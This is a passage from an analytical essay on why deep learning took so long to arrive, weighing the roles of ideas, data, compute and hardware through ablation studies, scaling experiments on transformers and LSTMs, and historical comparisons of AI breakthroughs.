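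Changing the loss and the optimizer removed ten errors without extra training passes. Adding shifted images and dropout removed another 40 but required far more training. Karpathy puts the total at almost four times the original training time, or nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. Extra passes alone barely helped the original network, so the new methods made additional computing useful.

On this task, better methods beat seven times more data, which favours the insight view. They also took less computation to train with than the extra data did. Karpathy notes that more data would have improved the 1989 network without slowing its reading of digits. But 100 passes through 50,000 digits come to 5 million training examples, about 30 times as many as in the original run, and would have taken the workstation three months. Even in 1993, a single training run on 60,000 digits could take Bell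 Labs three weeks.

After these changes Karpathy was running out of easy improvements. Weight normalization helped little, and a miniature vision transformer, a newer design, did worse than the convolutional network. He expected further large gains only from a larger network, and he concluded that in 1989 the lack of a bigger computer would soon have stopped him.

This experiment is useful because it varies methods, data and training time separately, which never happens in the historical record. But it covers one small network that reads neat, centred digits of ten kinds, and the digits are substitutes for the original data. A 60% cut in errors would have been valuable to a company that read cheques, but it is weak evidence about photographs. Karpathy also chose from 33 years of published methods and could test each choice within minutes. Fifty runs of the original length take little over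 an hour on his laptop, but would have taken five months on the 1989 workstation. The experiment therefore measures how much the recipe helped someone who already had it, but not the effort of finding it, which Gwern's argument depends on.

### Taking AlexNet apart

Researchers can also remove one part at a time from a working network, a test called an ablation. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported several in their 2012 paper. Removing any of the middle convolutional layers raised the error rate on a single guess by about two percentage points. A version with half as many filters, small enough for one GPU, did 1.7 points worse. Varying the colours of the training pictures lowered the error rate by a little over one point. Having strongly active units dampen others at the same position, an idea borrowed from inhibition between real nerve cells, lowered it by 1.4 points.

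These losses are small next to AlexNet's lead of almost 11 points over the runner-up, even allowing for the contest's five guesses per picture. The methods against overfitting mattered more. Krizhevsky and his co-authors trained on cropped and mirrored copies of the pictures, but they also needed dropout, without which they reported substantial overfitting.

Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, ran many more ablations on CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. They shrank the ImageNet pictures to 128 pixels a side so that each run took a day on one graphics card, and checked that the smaller pictures did not change the ranking of three well-known networks. The table gives the share of pictures each version labelled correctly with one guess.

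| Version of CaffeNet | Correct |
|---|---|
| Standard, 1.2 million training pictures | 47.1% |
| Tanh units | 40.1% |
| No activation function | 38.9% |
| 800,000 pictures | 43.8% |
| 600,000 pictures | 42.5% |
| 400,000 pictures | 39.3% |
| 200,000 pictures | 30.5% |
| Half as wide | 41.6% |
| Twice as wide | 53.3% |
| Several newer methods that need no extra compute | 53.0% |

Halving the number of filters in each layer (its width) cuts the computation in the convolutional layers roughly fourfold and lowers accuracy by 5.5 points. Using tanh instead of rectified units lowers accuracy by seven points, about as much as training on 450,000 images instead of 1.2 million. Differences in method, data and compute therefore have effects of similar size around AlexNet's scale, and more of one can partly make up for a shortage of another.

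A well-funded group that collected only 600,000 pictures in 2003 would have lost less than five points of accuracy. It could probably also have achieved a first success with one check per label. When Mishkin and colleagues gave 5% of the pictures a wrong label, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, and with 32% wrong labels the network still did slightly better than with 400,000 correctly labeled pictures. The labels could therefore have cost less than the estimated $50,000, which allowed for three checks per picture.

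The last row of the table shows the combined effect of a learned adjustment of the colours, newer activation functions, a mixture of two kinds of pooling and a steadier reduction of the learning rate. Most of these ideas appeared between 2013 and 2016. Together they improved CaffeNet about as much as doubling its width, which takes around four times the compute. Before 2010, hardware took a little over three years to improve fourfold, so ideas improved this network about as fast as hardware did. But the same changes made GoogLeNet, a more complex network, slightly worse, so changes that help one network may not help another.

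One-at-a-time ablations are biased because the other settings suit the part being removed. The tanh network used the same learning rate as the rectified one and might have done better with its own. But it also started from weights chosen by a method published in 2015, which a group in the 1990s did not have. Even from those weights, a network with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function like tanh but with outputs between 0 and 1, did not train at all. The 1986 work that popularized backpropagation used the sigmoid. Anyone who had tried it in a network like AlexNet, on any computer, might have concluded that deep networks could not learn.

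### Modern models on old computers

Some hobbyists have tried the reverse and run new designs on old machines. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reports on a transformer trained on a PDP-11, a minicomputer line from 1970. The transformer dates from 2017 and is the design behind today's language models. In *ATTN/11*, the project's builder, dbrll, trained a version with 1,216 weights to reverse a row of eight digits.

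A first program, written in Fortran, would have needed about 6.5 hours to train the network. Choosing a separate learning rate for each layer by hand cut that to an estimated 2.5 hours. Rewriting the program in the machine's own instructions, with whole-number arithmetic and tables in place of exponentials, cut it to 5.5 minutes on a real PDP-11/34A. Together, these changes made training about 70 times faster on the same hardware, a larger gain than the 44-fold saving that later image networks achieved over AlexNet. Even for a network this small, some modern methods needed too much memory for old machines. Adam, on which AdamW is based, would have tripled the memory that the weights took up, so dbrll used plain gradient descent instead.

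The PDP-11 could do the arithmetic of a transformer, but this is weak evidence that a lack of ideas caused the delay. Reversing digits is a toy problem that a few lines of ordinary code can solve, and it provides unlimited free, perfectly labelled examples. The network has an eighth as many weights as the 1989 digit reader. dbrll also worked out the design in a modern language, using AI tools and software that traces every intermediate value. A programmer in 1975 would have had to do that work on the PDP-11 while other people waited to use it.

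In a 2025 forum exchange, a commenter called rahen made a bolder claim, that research centres in the 1990s could have trained a language model with 300,000 weights. Rahen was replying to someone who had asked how anyone would have done that in 1997. The arithmetic supports the claim. At six FLOP per weight for each token, training on 100 million tokens takes 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A workstation that sustained 50 million FLOP per second would have finished in six weeks, and ASCI Red in about three minutes. It is much less clear that such a small model would have been useful enough to attract interest, or money for a larger one.

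Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson argue in MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* that many of AI's basic ideas existed by the 1960s, and that faster computers might have brought the missing ones sooner, because impressive results would have shown researchers where to look and attracted people and money. They estimate that training a model with about 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost $12 billion in 2012 and costs about $105 million in 2026. They also quote Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that speed limitations kept networks "relatively small".

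In both calculations, the choice of example largely determines the result. A model of today's size was bound to be unaffordable in 2012, and a task that fits into 32 kilobytes of memory was bound to run on a PDP-11. AlexNet lies between these extremes, so the training recipe matters in its case. The argument that more compute would have produced the missing ideas sooner is stronger, but it needs evidence about particular ideas, and one of them fits it poorly.

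### The rectified linear unit

The rectified linear unit turns negative inputs into zero. This takes a single comparison, so it needs less computation than tanh. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), Fukushima was inspired by how neurons work in the cat's visual cortex when he used the function in 1969. Alston Householder had already used it in 1941, in a mathematical model of nerve networks. Researchers widely adopted it for deep networks only between about 2010 and 2012. The rectified linear unit is the hardest case for the readiness view because it needs no special hardware, yet 43 years passed between Fukushima's use of it and AlexNet in 2012.

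Fukushima had a biological reason for using the rectifying function. A cell's output in the neocognitron stands for its firing rate, which cannot be negative. The network's S-cells rectify, while the output of its C-cells levels off like that of a sigmoid. An S-cell differs slightly from the modern rectified linear unit because it divides its excitation by a measure of inhibition before cutting off negative values. A reader in 1980 would have had to pick the simple function out of this more complicated formula and guess that it would help a different learning method.

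According to the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, sigmoids largely replaced rectification in the 1980s, perhaps because they work better in very small networks. In the early 2000s, researchers still avoided rectified units because of a "somewhat superstitious belief" that an activation function must not have a sharp corner. Backpropagation needs the function's slope, and a rectified unit has no single slope at zero, but in practice a program can pick one of the two slopes there. Neuroscientists did not share this worry, and *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) traces the function in their field to 1995 at the latest.

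In the July 2009 talk *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, LeCun (2009) attributed convolutional networks' poor results on Caltech 101 to the small number of training pictures. Within about a year, his own group reported that rectification and contrast normalization more than doubled such a network's score on the same pictures. LeCun, who knew these networks better than almost anyone, had mistaken a fault in their design for a shortage of data.

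Several groups then reached the same conclusion. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) found that rectified units did as well as tanh or better, and that with large labelled datasets deep networks of such units needed no unsupervised pre-training. They too argued from biology that the rectified unit models a real neuron better than either S-shaped function. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016), written in November 2011 but left unpublished for more than four years, starts from similar evidence that pre-training adds little once a network has suitable activation functions. Recalling the discovery in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics*, Bengio said "we could just change the nonlinearity". He and others had spent years on pre-training to get around a problem that rectified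 units largely removed.

The rectified unit also saved compute. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that it reached 25% training error six times faster with rectified units than with tanh. They wrote that they could not have experimented with networks as large as those in their paper using the older functions. At the pace hardware improved before 2010, a sixfold speedup would have taken a little over four years.

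A rough estimate suggests that a graduate student could have found the advantage of rectified units about a decade before the field did. Suppose the four-layer network needs ten million multiply-adds per picture and, with rectified units, trains in six passes through 50,000 pictures. Training would then take about 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP, or six times as much with tanh. A good computer in the late 1990s could sustain 50 million FLOP per second, so it would have needed about four days with rectified units and 25 with tanh. These inputs are guesses, and CIFAR-10 did not exist until 2009, although MNIST was available from 1998.

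Karpathy's experiment also gives the readiness side a reply. He tried the rectified unit alone in the original 1989 network, and it brought no substantial gain. Most of the improvement in that step came from dropout. Someone at Bell Labs who had remembered Fukushima's function and spent three days testing it would have found no gain worth reporting. This fits the textbook's remark about very small networks, and it also fits the kind of problem researchers then used to compare methods. cybertronai's *Hinton Problems* (2026) reruns 53 synthetic learning problems from Hinton's papers since 1981, all of which run on a laptop CPU. A function that mainly helps deep networks would rarely have stood out on problems of that size.

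The readiness view can explain why nobody adopted rectified units in the 1980s, but it has much more trouble explaining the delay from about 1998 to 2009. How much that delay hurt results is a separate question. DanNet won its contests without rectified units, and the tanh version of CaffeNet lost seven points of accuracy. If a loss of that size carried over to the contest, AlexNet would have had an error rate of about 22%, still ahead of the runner-up's 26.2%. Mishkin and colleagues also found that batch normalization, a 2015 technique that keeps the signals within a network in a steady range, brought the sigmoid network to 47.5% accuracy, slightly above the standard version with rectified units, so the rectified unit was one of several ways around the same difficulty.

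Adopting the rectified unit earlier would have helped most by reducing the compute that a large network needed. If the CIFAR-10 result holds at ImageNet's scale, a group that knew of the unit in 2003 could have trained such a network with a sixth of the compute and run many more trials. The group would still have had no large collection of labelled photographs, which the rectified unit did not help to create.

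## Experiments on whether an idea's value grows with computing power

The rectified linear unit helped little in the 1989 digit reader but a great deal in networks of AlexNet's size. An improvement is scale-dependent if its advantage over the older method grows with training compute. Some scale-dependent methods do worse than their rivals below a certain scale. Until ordinary research groups can afford to train beyond that scale, everyone who could use such a method may know about it, test it fairly and reject it. Decades later, this looks just like slow uptake, because the idea was published and nobody used it.

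If many ideas become useful only with more computing power, better communication would have achieved little, since it would only have led more people to run the same disappointing test. Researchers can check how common this is by training a method and its rival at several scales. The most thorough experiments of this kind use language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text.

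The experiments began as an attempt to explain a surprising estimate of algorithmic progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023. Their main model assumed that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They also fitted versions without that assumption and judged the difference negligible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for the saving by measuring the inventions behind it.

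### Improvements that stay the same size

Gundlach's team took a small transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time. After each change, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. The loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that actually come next.

| Newer method | Compute saved |
|---|---|
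| Activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44-fold |
| Normalizing signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| A simpler normalization rule | 1.09-fold |
| Learning-rate schedule | under 1.05-fold |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |

None of these changes halves the compute, and their savings overlap. The separately measured savings for four of them multiply to 3.55-fold, but when the team reversed all four at once, the network needed only 1.33 times as much compute. The older parts worked well together, but each did worse on its own in a modern network. The AlexNet ablations have the same bias.

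The 2017-style transformer also improved with scale at almost the same rate as the modern one, so the changes between them are worth about as much in a large network as in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that everything in this group gives less than a tenfold gain, and accounts for less than 10% of the total gain at the scale of the largest models of 2025. A small-scale test is enough to estimate roughly how much inventions like these are worth.

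Mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each word, may be in the wrong group. The team took its figure of a twofold saving from earlier papers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies that put the saving at sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and twentyfold at 10²⁰. The two studies disagree on the size of the saving, but both found that it grows with compute.

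### The transformer against the LSTM

Most of the remaining gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. In a transformer, each position in the text can draw directly on every earlier position.

The team trained both designs on the same web text at a dozen or more sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. In both cases the loss fell smoothly as compute grew, and a simple formula fits the results:

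loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute in FLOP. No amount of training can bring the loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer has A = 86.2 and α = 0.093, and the LSTM has A = 39.7 and α = 0.067. The LSTM's smaller A gives it a lower loss at very small scales, but the transformer's loss falls faster because its α is larger. The two curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP. Beyond that, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

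The table applies the formula at four scales. The second column converts the loss into the typical probability that the model gives to the right next word or piece of a word.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Probability of the right word | Compute an LSTM needs to match it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 in 215 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 in 64 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in 22 | 5 × 10²² | 540 |
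| 1.3 × 10²² (largest models of 2023) | 1 in 14 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |

These ratios use the rounded values of A and α, so they differ slightly from the paper's figures of 7.9 near the first scale and 3,360 for all the improvements together at the last scale.

The transformer only partly fits the pattern of a good idea that looks useless until the hardware is ready. A good computer of the late 1990s, sustaining 50 million FLOP per second, could have reached the crossing point in a little over two days. The Kentucky cluster of 2003 could have done the 10¹⁵ FLOP of the first row in about 35 minutes, and at that scale the transformer is already six times as efficient as the LSTM. A group in 2003 with the right recipe and enough text could therefore have measured the advantage, but nobody proposed the design until 2017. But the advantage would have been easy to overlook, because with 10¹⁵ FLOP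 each, the transformer gives the right word a probability of 1 in 215 and the LSTM 1 in 340, both too low to be useful in practice.

A correction to a widely used rule is a better example of an idea whose value grows with computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2022 a DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla after its model, showed that the formula called for too little text. According to calculations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the older rule required about 7% more compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 20% more at 10²⁰, and 3.7 times as much at the scale of the largest models of 2023. A careful researcher with a small budget could hardly have noticed the mistake. The delay was only two years because the laboratories doing the largest runs had the means and a strong reason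 to look.

### How much depends on extrapolation

The largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 estimate is for 10²². Ho called this "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI. Only the first row of the table above is entirely within the measured range, because matching the transformer in the second row would take an LSTM 40 times larger than any the team trained.

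Small errors in the slopes grow over such a distance. Gundlach's team changed the gap between the two values of α by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A less careful way of varying the gap gave a range from 17-fold to more than two million-fold. The paper's estimate of the total also fell from 6,930-fold in the ICML 2026 abstract to 3,360-fold in a later revision. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for how large it becomes.

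The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They concede that more tuning at every size might narrow the gap. They also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the single-layer one at all scales.

Despite these doubts, Ho gave considerable weight to the result, which undermines an assumption of Ho's own 2024 study. The two groups probably disagree about changes in slope because they used different data. The 2024 study analysed published models, and the later models were usually also larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of a better algorithm from that of more compute. Gundlach's team could vary the two independently.

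Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, partly checked the 2025 experiments against records from a public contest. Since 2024, contestants have competed to train a model of about 124 million weights to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Combined with estimates for earlier years, the records imply that algorithms became about 1.6 times as efficient each year at that model size between 2019 and 2026. The 2025 experiments give almost the same rate, 1.58, for 2012 to 2023 at 10¹⁸ FLOP. However, for 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the contest implies a 6.8-fold gain and the experiments only a 2.9-fold gain, so Gundlach thinks the 2025 paper probably missed some inventions. None of the contest's tricks clearly became more valuable with scale, and some probably work only at the contest's model size.

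### Better algorithms or better data

Forecasters often read figures like the disputed 22,000-fold one as a steady supply of new ideas, each worth some years of hardware progress. Steven Byrnes, who expects a more brain-like kind of AI to replace language models, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the figure is mostly an artefact of how Ho's team measured it. Suppose that transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. The 2024 study's method would record a tenfold improvement even if nobody had changed the algorithm in between. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, core algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018.

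Gundlach's team points out that measured improvement also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, assuming a constant twofold saving over them.

Byrnes admits to having no experience training language models, and revised the post after criticism. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team had not tested. The team replied that the paper covers only inventions up to mid-2023, the same period as the 2024 study.

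Byrnes wanted to test a 2018 guess by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a big budget and the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, might nearly match the best results of 2017 within three years. This is a strong version of the readiness view. Byrnes thinks the history of language models weakly favours it, but makes an exception for changes of approach that are hard to discover. The exception matters because a new design taken from the brain might well be such a change, and the transformer's late arrival suggests that some of these changes do not appear as soon as the hardware allows.

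Others credit much of the improvement to data. According to Ho's review, the researcher Beren Millidge makes the best argument for this. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text that resembles the tasks they care about, and they pay specialist companies large sums for more of it. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored each model on ten fairly easy question sets. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it 3.7-fold. The two effects were largely independent.

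Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. They think its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible by preventing instability and memory shortages, a benefit that does not appear in small experiments. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. If so, the benefit of better data shrinks with scale while the transformer's grows. Gundlach thinks part of the apparent gain from data came from using it better. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on the same limited collection many times, and Gundlach guesses that higher quality alone, with the amount of text fixed, cut the computing needed by only a factor of two to four.

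Some of these studies measured the loss and others measured answers to questions, so their numbers cannot simply be added or compared. But under either explanation, a long series of large algorithmic inventions is unlikely.

### How much compute the discoveries took

If an idea is valuable only at scale, finding it also takes a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 inventions used by the developers of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett added up the compute of all the experiments in the paper that introduced each invention. The transformer paper's experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the 36 inventions needed negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing these could take many chips.

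About half of the inventions would have been possible even if no researcher could have used more compute than it took to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that many laboratories used in 2025. Many useful ideas were therefore within reach of groups with far less money than the leading companies. But if we exclude inventions that needed almost no compute, the compute per invention grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year.

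The transformer experiments used about 85 times as much compute as AlexNet's training run. The supercomputer ASCI Red, running at its record speed, would have needed about 14 months to complete them. An ordinary group could not have repeated the experiments on the computers of 2000, though it could have run a much smaller version.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and the earlier research that each paper built on, so researchers used more compute than he counts. They might also have managed with less if compute had been scarce. Failed experiments can use a large share of the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. Gwern thought the compute needed for such experiments would have stopped researchers in the 1980s and 1990s.

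Forethought argues that more compute makes scale-dependent ideas easier to discover as well as more useful. If nobody had thought of the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would be about 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at current scales, so its discoverer would need little skill to see that it worked. An idea found late would also be more useful as soon as it was discovered. On this account, people tend to notice good ideas soon after the hardware makes them easy to notice, and someone who proposes one earlier gains little by doing so.

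*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for these results. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because their employers kept buying more compute. They had no reason to look for methods that work only on machines they could not use, and could not have confirmed that such a method worked. If compute had stopped growing, they might have found better methods for small training runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent now. The support vector machine, which worked well with the small datasets and ordinary processors of the 1990s, could be an earlier example. If this explanation is right, the available hardware determines which kinds of ideas people look for, and a group willing to work against the trend might find something useful years early.

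Hanson's argument about early bets on supercomputers depended on how much such a group could learn from small experiments. The results from language models are mixed. Small tests measured most of the ordinary improvements about correctly. They also ranked the transformer above the LSTM, but greatly understated its advantage. In Ho's review, Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A sponsor in the 1990s would thus have got useful hints from small experiments, but also many false leads.

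### Does the pattern hold for convolution?

All of these experiments concern language models from 2012 onwards, and the inventions they test owe little to neuroscience. Convolution, the neocognitron's main idea, may even become less valuable as computing power grows, because its built-in knowledge that position does not matter should help most when data and compute are scarce. Karpathy's results fit this, since a miniature vision transformer, which has less of this knowledge built in, did worse than the convolutional network on 7,291 small images of digits. Convolution should therefore have looked good early compared with a network without it.

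Vision researchers in the 2000s compared convolutional networks with support vector machines that used hand-designed features. The two methods performed about equally on Caltech 101, but convolutional networks did much better on ImageNet, which had about 40 times as many training pictures per category. Their advantage may grow with scale, but the two comparisons also differ in their pictures, their training recipes and the people who ran them. A cleaner test would train both methods, each with its best 2012 recipe, on larger and larger samples of ImageNet. If hand-designed features did better on all the smaller samples, the sceptics of 2005 were right about the datasets they had, and more attention to Fukushima's paper would not have changed their results.

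## Comparisons across many breakthroughs

The neocognitron is a single example from computer vision, which may be an unusual field. Finding that the same ingredient arrived last in many breakthroughs would be better evidence of what usually delays AI. According to the best-known comparison of this kind, that ingredient has been data.

### Six successes and their datasets

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross looked at six famous AI successes between 1994 and 2015. For each, he counted how many years earlier the main algorithm had been published and the main dataset had become available. The dates in brackets are calculated from his counts.

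| Success | Algorithm | Dataset | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (1994) | Hidden Markov model (1984) | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts (1991) | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov (1997) | NegaScout (1983) | 700,000 grandmaster games (1991) | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation (2005) | Statistical translation (1988) | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text (2005) | 17 | 0 |
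| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! (2011) | Mixture of experts (1991) | 8.6 million documents (2010) | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects (2014) | Convolutional network (1989) | ImageNet (2010) | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games (2015) | Q-learning (1992) | Arcade Learning Environment (2013) | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of hidden states that produce the sounds. NegaScout efficiently searches through possible chess moves, and Q-learning estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring.

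Wissner-Gross's averages, about 18 years and less than three, agree with the recalculated figures. He suggests that key algorithms often go unused until a large, high-quality dataset becomes available. Paying for good datasets might therefore bring breakthroughs ten times faster than algorithmic advances alone.

The averages depend on how he dated each case. He starts convolutional networks in 1989, when LeCun's group trained them with backpropagation. Starting from the neocognitron instead raises the average algorithm lag to 19.7 years. The Atari case could end with *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which reported a system that beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. The dataset lag would then be zero.

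The date for speech is the hardest to accept. Wissner-Gross writes that machines reached human level on spontaneous speech in 1994, but Mnih and colleagues listed speech recognition among deep learning's recent breakthroughs in 2013. If the breakthrough came in 2013 instead, the newspaper recordings were already 22 years old, and the average dataset lag rises from 2.7 to 5.8 years.

Some datasets are dated by when a team last gathered or updated the material, not by when enough of it first existed. Wissner-Gross dates Watson's documents, which came from sources such as Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, to an update one year before the contest, though the previous versions would probably have worked nearly as well. Google gathered its text in the same year that its translation system succeeded. When a team collects data only after deciding to build a system, the data will almost always look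 like the last ingredient, even if the team started because computers had become fast enough. This objection doesn't apply to ImageNet, because Li began it when few vision researchers expected large neural networks to work.

The comparison has no column for computing power, which was important to Deep Blue's success. By Moravec's figures, Deep Blue's chess hardware had about 6,000 times the power of the computers that AI researchers typically used in 1998. An ordinary computer with the same 700,000 games would not have beaten Kasparov. The steady progress of chess programs before 1997 is also much more consistent with growing computing power than with the arrival of one collection of games.

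### What the gap would look like by chance

Long lags can arise without anyone neglecting anything. Suppose a success needs two ingredients, and each arrives at a random time within the same 30 years. On average, the earlier one arrives after 10 years and the later one after 20. The success comes as soon as both are there, so the earlier ingredient waits 10 years and the later one does not wait at all. Each ingredient is equally likely to be the earlier one, so over many cases each has a mean lag of five years. For n ingredients arriving over T years, the formula is:

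mean lag = T × (n − 1) / (2 × (n + 1))

The mean lag is 7.5 years with three ingredients and nine years with four, so each ingredient looks more neglected when a breakthrough requires more of them.

Wissner-Gross's gap is too large and too regular to come from this model. If algorithms and datasets were equally likely to arrive last, datasets would arrive last in all six cases only 1 time in 64. The comparison is decent evidence that the data came after the algorithm in these successes, but it does not show why. The same pattern would appear if computing power had arrived even later, or if teams had gathered data only once everything else was in place.

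The six algorithms also all date from 1983 to 1992, while the breakthroughs are spread over 21 years, so the algorithm lag grows almost automatically with the date of the breakthrough. Wissner-Gross chose only successful cases. A fair test would include datasets that led to no breakthrough, such as Caltech 101, and algorithms that people tried on good data without success.

His essay also contains a forecast, which is a better test because he made it before the outcome. He suggested that the algorithms and hardware might already exist for machines to write long creative compositions, pass standard examinations or even pass the Turing test within a few years, if people trained them on the right datasets. Machines soon learned to write long texts and pass examinations, so he was right about the timing. But they used the transformer, which appeared the year after the essay, and far more computing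 power than anyone had used in 2016. Raw text had been plentiful for years. By Wissner-Gross's own account, Google had 1.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2005, about six times the 300 billion on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Data was therefore not the last ingredient for that breakthrough, although better-chosen text later helped a great deal.

Jack Morris revived the argument in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, which traces four breakthroughs to new sources of data. Deep networks learned from ImageNet, transformers from the web, chatbots from people's ratings of their answers, and reasoning models from programs that check answers, such as calculators and compilers. Morris thinks the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s. As evidence that model design matters little, he describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting a rival to the transformer and got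 roughly equal results on the same data.

However, Morris dates each data source from its first use at scale, so by definition the data arrive at the same time as the success. Compilers, for example, are older than the neocognitron, but they became useful for training only once language models could write programs worth checking, so something other than compilers was missing.

### The hardware lottery

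Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, and that a good idea that doesn't suit them looks like a failure. This is a form of the readiness view in which the design of the machines matters as well as their speed. It also makes the delay depend more on people's choices, since companies might have built suitable chips earlier if they had seen a reason to.

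Hooker's main example is what she calls the lost decades of neural networks. An ordinary processor can carry out almost any sequence of instructions, but its data has to pass through a single channel from memory, so it spends much of a neural network's training waiting for numbers to multiply. A specialized chip could avoid this delay, but for decades ordinary chips improved so quickly that they soon overtook any specialized one. A new chip also typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. GPUs overcame these obstacles because people bought them for video games, and Hooker calls their later use for neural networks a fluke.

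Some companies and laboratories built parallel computers earlier. According to Hooker, most of them, including the Connection Machine of 1985, suited logic programs better than neural networks. The Connection Machine's maker, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ended. Chips designed for neural networks, such as the analog one from Bell Labs, did not last either, because every revision required manufacturing new silicon and there was no mass market to cover the cost.

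Software also favoured the logic programs. Into the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suit rules and logical expressions. Neural-network researchers mostly worked in lower-level languages and, according to Hooker, did not have a healthy supply of neural-network software until the 2000s.

She gives an example of how much hardware matters. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. But the example also weakens her case as an explanation of the whole delay. Google could have bought as many GPUs as it needed in 2012, more than five years after Nvidia announced CUDA, yet its researchers still used ordinary processors. By then the chips were available, and the problem was knowing how to use them.

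Hooker also writes that training deep networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible". This is too strong, because LeCun's group had trained a seven-layer network by 1998. The GPU speedups give a rough idea of how long the wrong hardware delayed progress. At one doubling every 20 months, Microsoft's fourfold gain of 2006 equals a little over three years of hardware progress, and DanNet's 60-fold gain of 2011 equals almost ten. Even by the larger figure, the hardware lottery explains only about a decade of the time between the neocognitron and AlexNet, and some of that reflects newer chips rather than luck.

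Others think the same thing is happening now. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers may lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing one word after another. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), which promotes a rival design, calls the transformer the "ultimate winner of the GPU era" because all its work reduces to the multiplications that GPUs do best.

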